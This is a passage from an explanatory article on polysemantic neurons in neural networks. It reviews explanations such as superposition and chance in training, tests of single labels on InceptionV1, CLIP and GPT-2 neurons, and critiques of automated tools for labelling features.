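- Small regions should have a single meaning even where directions don't. Most clusters of nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did. But directions that they extracted with a standard statistical method also turned out to be largely monosemantic, which is awkward for the strongest version of the account.
- Boundaries should be denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. They were, by a small but statistically significant margin that grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
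- A scaled pattern should change its meaning where it crosses many boundaries. This held only in part. The boundaries were densest about halfway down towards zero, while scaling up changed the predicted class in places where there were few boundaries.

They were not sure the gains justified the extra complexity. Chan adds that the scaling result may not hold for modern language models, which normalise the size of their activations.

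If the account is right, the same unit can mean one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly, or its meaning can depend on which other neurons are on. The labeller would then need to state the range in which a label holds. A new label for the whole unit would not fix the misfit, and neither would a set of directions that hold everywhere. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also objects to assigning a concept to an entire neuron. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for one class of film review overlapped by more than 60% with the top 30% for the other class. This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because neurons that respond to film reviews in general would appear in both groups.

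Chan also considers networks that memorise data in dense binary codes with no meaningful features. The known constructions are probably too contrived for training to produce, but if a network did use such a code, neither redescribing a unit nor splitting it into several features would explain it.

### Sharing that arises by chance

A single neuron can also come to represent several features by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, shows this in a small network that learns to reproduce its input. The network has one possible feature per input and at least as many hidden neurons as features. A penalty on total activation pushes the network to use few neurons for each feature.

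The weights start out random, so some neuron happens to respond to dogs slightly more than the others. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows while the rest shrink, until only that neuron represents dogs. If the same neuron also happened to respond most to airplanes at the start, it may end up representing both.

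Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. Half the time they push it in the same direction, so they interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. In the other half, dogs make the activation positive and airplanes make it negative. (These neurons, unlike those in InceptionV1, can have negative activations.) The output layer can tell the two apart by the sign, so nothing in training separates them. With n(n−1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

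$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across that range of widths matched the formula well.

One commenter objected that the result probably depends on each input containing only one feature. If dogs and airplanes sometimes appeared together, their effects on the neuron would cancel and the network would make errors, so training would favor separating them. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features seldom occur together. They also acknowledged that their penalty isn't common in practice. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.), the workshop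 paper on the same idea, identifies random noise in the neurons as another possible cause.

On this explanation, widening the layer doesn't help much, because the shared neurons disappear only when m approaches n². Retraining from a different random start should produce different pairings, although one might expect the same under superposition. *Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes an experiment in which one duplicates the neuron, halves the outgoing weights, adds a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and trains briefly, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. Decomposition is the right way to explain the existing network, because the network does keep the features apart. In the toy version, this takes only one label for positive activations and another for negative ones.

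### Which explanations have evidence from real models

The following table applies the explanations to 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1.

| Explanation | What one would expect of 4e:55 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One unnamed variable | It fires on new pictures that have the shared property but show neither cats nor cars | Redescription |
| Features represented jointly | Cats and cars often appear in the same training pictures, and later layers treat them alike | A label for the combination, or a list label |
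| Fewer features than neurons, rotated | A single linear transformation of the layer separates cats, cars and everything else | Decomposition, with a dictionary no larger than the layer |
| Superposition | Cats and cars have separate directions, among more features than the layer has neurons | Decomposition, with a larger dictionary |
| Non-linear coding | Its effect on later layers switches between cat and car with its strength, or with which other neurons are on | Separate labels for separate ranges |
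| Chance in training | The sharing persists in layers with neurons to spare, and the pairing differs between training runs | Decomposition |

Chan had no confirmed case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and no clear idea of what demonstrating one would involve. Most of the evidence since then still comes from small networks. Lecomte et al. and Adler et al. show how sharing arises in networks simple enough to analyse completely, but not how often it arises that way in large ones. Shi et al. conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model each explanation accounts for.

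They also cite the BERT study's finding that random directions produced coherent-looking patterns in their top examples about as often as real neurons did. Such a pattern is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations.

Without measured frequencies, the first hypothesis has to be based on the cases themselves. Superposition is a sensible first guess for a language-model neuron that fires on academic citations and Korean text, which are hard to connect through any single quantity or correlation. It is a worse guess when the cases could be high values of one quantity, as with x+y. In that situation, testing a few well-chosen inputs takes much less work than training a dictionary.

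## Testing a new single description

A single label that covers all of a unit's known cases is easy to find, because any two things have something in common. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, are both roughly symmetrical and have a pair of shiny round parts. The test of such a label is therefore how well it predicts the unit's responses to new inputs.

### Held-out inputs and near misses

A researcher can test a proposed label in four steps:

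1. List the unit's known cases and how strongly it responds to each, then propose one content that covers them all.
2. Collect held-out inputs, which have the proposed property but belong to none of the known cases.
3. Collect near misses, which resemble the known cases but lack the property.
4. Write down the responses that the label implies, then measure the unit's responses to both groups and to some random inputs.

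If the label is right, the held-out inputs should activate the unit about as strongly as the known cases do, and the near misses should not activate it. The property isn't sufficient if held-out inputs fail to activate the unit, and it isn't necessary if near misses do. Held-out inputs also distinguish the new label from one that only lists the known cases, which predicts that the unit won't activate on anything else.

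The groups don't have to be large. Suppose 30 varied held-out inputs all leave the unit silent. If the unit responded to even a tenth of such inputs, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Olah and colleagues tested a family of neurons in InceptionV1 in this way. Their proposed label was "curves", with each neuron responding to curves at a particular angle. They drew artificial curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and each neuron fired only near its expected angle. Straight lines and sharp corners, which are near misses for a curve, did not activate the neurons strongly. The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one neuron. Its response gradually faded as the neuron for the next angle began to fire, a pattern that a wrong label would be unlikely to predict by luck. Even so, Olah and colleagues accepted that a rare second kind of input might also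 activate these neurons.

### Generating inputs from the unit

A person choosing held-out inputs will think of only some of the possibilities. Feature visualization helps because it uses the network to generate images. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it raised that activation, so the image separates what drives the neuron from what often appears alongside it in photographs.

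One image may show only one of the unit's cases, though. *Feature Visualization* (2017) deals with this by generating several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For each image, it calculates a table **G** from the activations of one layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

Here aᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), where a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. The table records which channels are active together, which gives a rough summary of the image's textures and shapes. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images, p and q:

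$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \cos(\mathbf{G}_p, \mathbf{G}_q)$$

The method raises the neuron's activation and the diversity term together. The cosine is high when two tables are similar, and raising the diversity term lowers it, which makes the images less alike.

Researchers successfully redescribed unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1. A single generated image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the label "top of a dog's head". The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward-curving edges, so the researchers changed the label to something close to "fur texture". Photographs that activated the unit broadly fit the new label, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The spoon is a good held-out input because the old label gives no reason to expect the unit to respond to it.

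Testing the same rival labels can also give the opposite result. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks whether neuron 4b:409 detects dog heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. All three labels fit the photographs that activate it most, but the generated image combines snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which favours "dog head".

Generated images can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* warns that pressure for diversity sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes. This pressure can also make the images differ in unnatural ways, so it is worth checking any idea drawn from them against real photographs.

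### Is the cat-and-car neuron a sleekness detector?

A popular argument about 4e:55, the neuron that responds to cats and cars, considers whether it might represent "sleekness". The label covers the known cases reasonably well, and it makes different predictions from "cats or cars":

| Pictures | If the content is sleekness | If the unit responds to cats or cars |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haired cats, sports cars | Fire | Fire |
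| Snakes, dolphins, polished kettles | Fire | Silent |
| Scruffy long-haired cats, boxy old jeeps | Weak or silent | Fire |

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, gives a version of this argument with snakes and ferrets as the other sleek things. It says that researchers ran "experiments like this on neurons like this one" and that the neurons activated only on cats and cars, but it doesn't name any experiment. Tsugrii (2025), in *Features*, a chapter of an online guide to interpretability, writes that the original researchers tested for "curvedness" or "sleekness" and found that snakes and ferrets did not activate the neuron, but also gives no source.

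The researchers report no test with snakes or ferrets in their discussions of the neuron. *Feature Visualization*, which described the neuron first, shows diverse generated images containing cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and used those images to rule out "some subtle shared feature". *What are polysemantic neurons?*, which seems to be another version of the AISafety.info article, also cites only the diverse images. The snakes and ferrets probably began as an illustration that later writers mistook for an experiment.

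The most detailed argument comes from a note in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). It considers a more specific shared property, that cat eyes and car lights may look alike. If the neuron detected only eyes and headlights, the generated images would not need to show anything else. But they showed a coherent cat head, "whiskers and all", and also the chrome and corners of a car. Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

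This is good evidence that the neuron isn't responding to a small visual part that cats and cars share, even one nobody has thought to name. It is weaker evidence against sleekness, because the method finds what activates a neuron most strongly. If the neuron responded to snakes at half strength, a handful of images might not include any. Measuring its response to photographs of snakes would quickly show whether it responds to them.

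Snakes and kettles would test "sleek" better than ferrets would. Ferrets have furry, whiskered faces, like the fox faces in the original images, so the neuron could respond to them because of the face alone. If the neuron didn't respond to snakes and kettles, "sleek" would be wrong, and changing it to "sleek, except for snakes and kettles" would only record the failure. Some other shared property could still be right, but someone would have to propose it and show that it predicts the neuron's responses to new inputs.

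### High-low frequency detectors

A strange collection of cases sometimes turns out to fit a single description. One neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 fires on the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Olah and colleagues at first found neurons of this type confusing but later came to see them as simple.

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Grass has a high spatial frequency and a clear sky has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies 15 neurons in one layer that respond to high frequency on one side of the area they cover and low frequency on the other. The photographs of the microphone and the hummingbird fit this pattern because each shows a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background.

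The neuron also fires where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark. In both cases the frequency changes without one object ending and another beginning, so these examples support the new label over "object boundary", which might otherwise seem to fit the same photographs.

The researchers then generated artificial patterns with high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The patterns contained no microphones or feathers, so a list of the original objects would not have predicted any response. The generated images that activated one of the neurons most strongly also kept the contrast in frequency, while their other details varied.

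The label isn't perfect. The earlier neurons that supply the high-frequency signal also respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why those colours appear in the generated images. But this would add only a little to the label, which already predicts most of the behaviour.

Similar neurons appear in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Some neuroscientists also suggested to Olah and colleagues that animal brains might contain them. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found something close to this in mice. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a fine texture in one part of the area they cover, with little sensitivity to its exact position, and to a low-frequency pattern in a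 fixed position in the other part. The mouse result makes it less likely that the category is a quirk of one network or of the way people looked at it, though it doesn't test the label of any particular neuron in InceptionV1.

### One subject in photographs, drawings and words

The cases that activate a unit can share a subject rather than a visual feature. Goh and colleagues found a "Spider-Man neuron" in the image side of CLIP that responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings and to an image of the printed word "spider". These have no shape or colour in common, so a new description based on appearance would fail. By comparison, a face-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

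The label "Spider-Man" may still be too narrow, since the neuron also responds to ordinary spiders. Testing the neuron on pictures of scorpions and of other superheroes would help show how broad the label should be.

The team tested a neuron that responds to Donald Trump more carefully. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person sorted them into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

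Goh and colleagues also searched for photographs of 11 people, including Trump, giving a speech at a microphone. This is a good way to find near misses because the setting stays much the same while the person changes. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Under the strict label "pictures of Donald Trump", the response to Pence would be an error. Goh and colleagues instead compare such neurons to topics that centre on one person and include related people and symbols. The topic label also predicts which of the weaker responses should be larger. They acknowledge that their plots of categories against activation measure precision, not recall.

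The right label can also depend on activation strength. One neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols associated with East Africa. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to depend mostly on people's ethnicity.

If a neuron represents a subject in any form, writing a word on a picture should have some of the same effects as showing the object it names. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. In tests on 1,000 photographs, this attack succeeded 36.4% of the time. Writing "trash" on a photograph changed its class to "waste container" 95.4% of the time. These results support the idea that CLIP treats the word and the object alike, beyond the fact that one neuron fires on both.

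However, the attacks do not show that each neuron involved represents only one thing. The neuron that responds to waste containers and the word "trash" also responds to necklaces.

### Where the CLIP researchers found mixtures

Goh and colleagues found a single subject for many neurons, but not all. In a sample of 50, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% to be uninterpretable so far. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%.

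Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to things that seem suspiciously related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". Their concepts overlap superficially in one form, such as spelling, and then extend in unrelated directions.

An obvious new description of the first neuron is "words containing *Phil*." If that is right, the neuron should respond to the printed word "philosophy" but not to a wordless photograph of a Philadelphia landmark. If it also fired on the landmark, the shared spelling could be part of the reason one neuron came to respond to all these cases without being what the neuron represents now.

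Goh and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the concepts apart, or that the concepts may still be hard to distinguish in some images. The overlap may also make it easier to pack several features into the same neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. They did not rule out coincidence.

### Word forms and word senses

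In language models, spelling is a more serious candidate for a single description. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers may be responding only to the spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigate how much apparent polysemanticity this explains.

They compare pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design. The words in this table illustrate the four conditions:

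| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "kick" |

The experiment used 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had marked each word's sense. For every pair of sentences, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the target word and measured how similar the two patterns were. "Bank" and "lender" should produce more similar patterns than the two senses of "bank" if neurons mainly represent meaning, and less similar patterns if they mainly represent word form.

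The lexical contribution ratio summarises the comparison:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - O_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{O_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - O_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

Each O is the average overlap in one condition. If sharing a word adds w to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds m, with no interaction, the ratio is (w − m)/(w + m). It is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 when only the word contributes. The interaction was small in the experiments, so this is a reasonable way to read the results.

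In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. By the formula, sharing a word contributed about 6.5 times as much as sharing a meaning in the first layer, and about 1.8 times as much in the last. The same word produced more overlap than the same meaning in all nine models tested, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. The main result also held for 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences.

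This comparison is somewhat biased against meaning, because two uses of "bank" share exactly the same word, while synonyms such as "bank" and "lender" share only roughly the same meaning. Some of the gap may therefore come from imperfect synonyms. In addition, only 251 of the 407 words had usable synonyms.

We should also expect word identity to affect the activations, because the network receives it as input. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the same ratio for the list of numbers that represents each token before the network processes it. The ratio for neurons exceeded this baseline only in the first layer, and only in models that read text from left to right. In GPT-2, the ratio was 0.713 for the baseline, 0.735 for the first layer and 0.629 for the second. The results fit a simple account in which the network starts with the word and gradually computes its meaning, while keeping some information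 about the word itself.

### Removing neurons for one sense

The overlap results describe whole layers. To study individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much each neuron's average activation differed between two senses of a word, relative to the usual variation in its activation. They called a neuron "sense-selective" if this difference was greater than 2, and "sense-blind" if it was below 0.5 and the neuron's activation was above the median. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

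They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages, which removes the information those neurons carry about the current sentence. The table gives the effect on GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Each row is an average over 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
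| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing neurons selective for one sense mainly worsened predictions for that sense, but the effect was much larger for sense B. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses those neurons to distinguish meanings.

It doesn't establish what the sense-blind neurons do. If they carried the word's identity, removing them should harm predictions for both senses, yet this had less effect than removing random neurons. But other neurons may carry the same information. Simple classifiers trained to recognise the word from sense-blind, sense-selective or random neurons all reached about 85% accuracy.

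"Sense-blind" may also be too strong a name. On the 20 Wikipedia nouns, a classifier using only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons identified the correct sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for sense-selective neurons. In a separate test on the original words, the sense-blind neurons reached only 41.9%, which Ait Hou and Hwa describe as near chance. The higher figure suggests that neurons with little individual preference for a sense can still represent it in combination, which relabelling each neuron with a word would miss.

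### Do "bank" neurons have one content?

Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the sense-blind neurons as representing a word form before the network has resolved which meaning applies. If they are right, a neuron that fires on both kinds of bank should be redescribed rather than split into several features. They argue that such a neuron shouldn't count as evidence that the network has packed two concepts into one place, but they do not deny that superposition also occurs.

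The label "the word *bank*" is easy to test for a single neuron. Good held-out inputs would use the word in other senses, as in "blood bank" or "the plane began to bank". Near misses would include "lender" and "riverside", which are related to the familiar meanings but don't contain the word, and "tank", which looks similar. The new label would be justified if the neuron fired on the first group but not the second.

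The opening example in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* would fail this test. It describes a neuron that activates for "lender" and "riverside", which share no word form, so "the word *bank*" cannot explain such a neuron, if one exists.

Ait Hou and Hwa estimated how many neurons the word-form explanation covers by correcting a standard polysemanticity score. For neurons that responded consistently to a particular word, they subtracted the expected effect of word form. This reclassified 6.5% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer, and an average of 10.4% across layers. They call the correction a conservative lower bound because it considered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. But it is the most direct estimate in the study, and it doesn't support treating word form as the usual explanation.

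They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word form. The dataset was built around ambiguous words, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary text.

Choosing 50 detectors per word creates another difficulty. A layer of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, and 50 detectors for each of the 407 words makes 20,350 assignments, or about 6.6 per neuron. At least one neuron must therefore count as a detector for seven or more words. Redescribing such a neuron as a detector of "bank" would remove the apparent conflict between money and rivers, but the neuron would still respond to several unrelated words.

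Ait Hou and Hwa also tried removing word identity from the activations of a whole layer. They identified directions that separated words from their synonyms, and reported that removing 20 of these reduced the lexical ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. However, the published figures conflict, because they show same-word pairs becoming more similar and synonyms less similar, which would widen the gap between them, but also show the gap shrinking. If the reductions are correct, they suggest that word identity is spread across many neurons, so redescribing individual neurons isn't the only repair to consider.

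### A latent that fires on 232 words

The same problem affects SAEs. Of the latents active on the test words, 18% to 36% barely distinguished the two senses, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, a dictionary with four times as many latents gave similar results.

These percentages do not apply to all the latents in a dictionary, and a latent that responds equally to two senses of a word isn't necessarily a detector for that word. A latent for nouns in general would also respond equally to both senses of "bank". Showing that a latent represents the word also requires showing that it does not activate on other words.

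Latent 5132 in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries fails that part of the test. Its label on Neuronpedia is about "intensifying adjectives and adverbs", but it responds similarly to both senses of 232 words, 57% of those in the study, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". It also fires on 47.5% of all inputs, far too often for the existing label. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it represents lexical form.

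If the latent responds to word form, it is unclear which form. "The word *foot*" can't be right, because the latent also fires on "church" and "kick". "Word form in general" is no better, because every input contains a word form and the latent does not fire on 52.5% of them. The experiment gives good reason to reject the old label but does not supply a new one. The latent could respond to something broad about grammar or position, or it could have no content that a short label can capture. A sensible next step would be to compare the inputs on which it fires with those on which it does not, propose a property that separates them, and test that property on new text.

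## Counting concepts with automated procedures

Proposing a single description and testing it by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have built tools that choose between one description and several. Most of these tools sort the inputs that activate a unit into groups, label each group, and treat very different labels as a sign that the unit is polysemantic. However, the groups can all be examples of a single concept. The user also often sets the number of groups before running the tool on the unit.

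### Five clusters for every unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a tool that writes five labels for each neuron or latent in a language model:

1. It runs web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and keeps 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's average activations, spread evenly across that range.
2. A separate model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
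3. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the embeddings into five clusters.
4. A language model reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active words marked, and writes a short label for what they share.

PRISM then embeds the five labels and calculates their average similarity. A low average counts as evidence that the unit is polysemantic. OpenAI listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

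The researchers test a label by having a language model write ten texts that match it, then comparing the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The AUC is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more strongly than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the averages for 60 GPT-2 XL neurons.

| Source of the five labels | Best label | Average label |
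|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels shuffled between neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels from the original GPT-2 XL study scored 0.64. PRISM scored 0.85, but that is the score of the best of its five labels. The best of five labels written for other neurons scores 0.65, about the same as one label written for the right neuron. PRISM's best label clearly beats that, so it does describe the neuron. PRISM's average label scores no better than the older single label.

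If a neuron represented five concepts, all five labels should score well. Based on the figures, the four labels other than the best average about 0.60, compared with 0.49 when shuffled. They therefore carry some information, but five wordings of one concept would too.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best label scored 0.71 and the average label 0.52. On latents from two other models, the best of five labels scored the same as or slightly below the single label written by a rival method.

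### How one content gets several labels

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* defends the fixed number of clusters by arguing that a monosemantic unit will get five similar labels. This works when the unit's content is an ordinary topic. For one neuron, nearly every label mentioned units of time, and a human labeller also wrote "time measurements" for most of the same clusters. However, the labeller was a co-author of the paper and rated only six units.

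The defence fails when the content is abstract and appears across different subjects. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to microphones, hummingbirds and watermarks, and any method that groups pictures by subject would separate these. In text, a neuron that fires on the word "bank" would produce one cluster about money and another about rivers. PRISM's instructions also tell the labelling model to look for overarching concepts and not to list the marked words or quote from the texts. This would steer it away from the correct label, "the word *bank*".

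Embedding the whole excerpt creates a similar problem. A neuron that fires on "a" and "an" will fire in texts on every subject, so the clusters will group the texts by subject. Since one of the labels for the GPT-2 XL neuron above concerns indefinite articles, it would be worth checking whether articles also explain its other four clusters.

Bad labels can also raise or lower the score. The five labels for a Llama neuron were often almost as different from one another as labels picked at random. The paper interprets this as a sign that Llama's labels are probably more diverse than those of other models. But the Llama labels had an average AUC of 0.52, close to chance, and inaccurate labels can differ whatever the neuron does. Latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, had the most similar labels, but those labels had an average AUC of 0.43 and so did not describe the latents.

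The choice of five is also arbitrary, and the paper leaves the effect of changing it to future work. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always uses two clusters. *Circuit Insights* (2025) groups inputs partly by the earlier parts of the network that drive a latent, and it lets the number of clusters vary. But the clusters it found for one latent changed when a distance setting went from 0.7 to 0.8.

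### Clustering sentences about the neuron

NeuronScope, the system that Liu and colleagues built to write several descriptions per neuron, does not fix the number either, but it clusters sentences from explanations instead. GPT-4o first writes several explanations of the neuron from its strongest examples, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. The system embeds these sentences and groups any two or more that are close together. Each group becomes a "semantic mode" of the neuron, so the count depends on how GPT-4o happened to describe it.

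The procedure turned three explanations of a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into 16 sentences and then into six descriptions. Three of the six descriptions concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in program code, so the procedure counted one idea several times. It also lost the idea of calculation, which appeared in two of the 16 sentences but in none of the six descriptions.

A second neuron in the same layer fires on Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and other American towns. The older single label, from Choi and colleagues' system, described these as US cities, often named in connection with a university. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town, so the first description falls within the second, which falls within the third. These are three guesses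 about how broad one concept is. Testing the neuron on American towns without universities and on university towns abroad would help choose between them.

In a final stage, GPT-4o rewrites each description up to five times and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations. This raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Rewriting never changes the number of descriptions, even if two of them converge. Liu and colleagues again compared against their own system, this time without the rewriting stage, so the result shows that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one well-revised description would.

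Neurons in Llama averaged about twice as many descriptions as those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons may really respond to more concepts, or GPT-4o may have written longer and more varied explanations for them. The study also used the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical of the rest.

### Competing hypotheses

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system of AI agents that tests rival labels directly. For each label, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 similar texts that should not. It runs the texts through the model and ranks the labels on seven metrics, most of them scores for a single label. It then revises the label based on its failures and repeats the process.

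InterpAgent flags a unit as polysemantic when at least two labels with different meanings score well enough and neither dominates the other. One label dominates another if it is at least as good on all seven metrics and better on at least one. This is rare between labels of similar quality: if each metric were an independent coin toss, one of two equally good labels would score higher on all seven only 1 time in 64. The flag therefore depends mainly on how high a score counts as good enough and on a language model's judgement that the labels differ in meaning.

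The table compares a latent that InterpAgent classed as monosemantic with one that it flagged. Effect size is the difference in average activation between the two groups of texts, measured in standard deviations.

| Latent | Label, in brief | Average rank | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| French phrasing | Informal French about technology and online communication | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| French phrasing | French colloquial expressions about technology | 2.28 | 2.24 |
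| Flagged | Code snippets and equations | 2.29 | 13.07 |
| Flagged | Medical research terms | 2.57 | 0.99 |
| Flagged | Compound or hyphenated terms from pharmacology and geometry | 3.36 | 8.54 |

The French latent is a good example of redescription. Its first label, about knowledge and technology, had an effect size of zero because it omitted that the texts were in informal French. All four revised labels mention French.

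But two of those four labels are nearly identical, and one had an effect size of 1.39 while the other had −0.72. The negative value means that the latent activated more on texts that should not have activated it than on texts that should have. Since the labels are so similar, most of the gap must come from the texts that the system wrote to test them. A tie or a win based on 24 texts could easily change with a new set.

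The flagged latent's two leading labels have similar average ranks, but the effect size is 13 times larger for code and equations than for medical research. Ranking ignores the size of a difference, and both labels had perfect scores on three of the metrics. The evidence that this latent responds to medical terms is therefore weaker than the similar ranks suggest.

A tie can also mean that nobody proposed the right single description. Code, equations and hyphenated drug names all contain dense technical notation, and none of the six labels that InterpAgent considered covers all three. Chess moves and knitting patterns would be good held-out inputs for testing a label such as "technical notation". If they activated the latent, it would need a new description, but if they did not, that would rule out only this label.

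### Whether the revised labels beat the first one

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that revision consistently improved on the first label. Each unit's original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. A revised label came first for 63.5% of units when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, with four revised labels, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time.

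The Gemini result is almost exactly what chance would give. With Claude, revised labels won for 50 of 60 units, when chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won 36.6% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so a typical revision by that model made the label worse. Writing five labels and keeping the best may still be worthwhile, but five separate first attempts might do just as well, and a fair test of revision would compare the two.

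### Comparing clusters with chance

Even a shapeless cloud of points will split into clusters if an algorithm has to split it. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to correct for this. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron in ResNet-50, embed them with CLIP, and try dividing them into two, three, four or five clusters. The index, PSI, multiplies three scores:

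- **Separation (S)** measures how far apart the clusters are. For each patch, it compares the average distance *a* to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster, as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A patch with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6.
- **Class alignment (Q)** measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's own classes.
- **Distinctness (D)** measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the cluster's similarity to the best-matching description and to the second best.

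Gupta and Kumar compare each score with the same score calculated on randomised data. They convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. A neuron at chance on all three scores would have a PSI of 0.5³, or 0.125.

The null for S doesn't work as a baseline because it rotates all 50 embeddings together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The patch in the example still has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 after any rotation, so its score is still 0.6. Apart from small variations in the clustering algorithm, real and rotated data should therefore give the same S. Yet S reportedly separates real neurons from the null perfectly in the last group of layers, with an AUC of 1.000. The procedure as described can't produce that result, so the code probably did something different. A more useful null would draw 50 points from a single cloud with the same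 overall spread, to measure how well one group appears to split.

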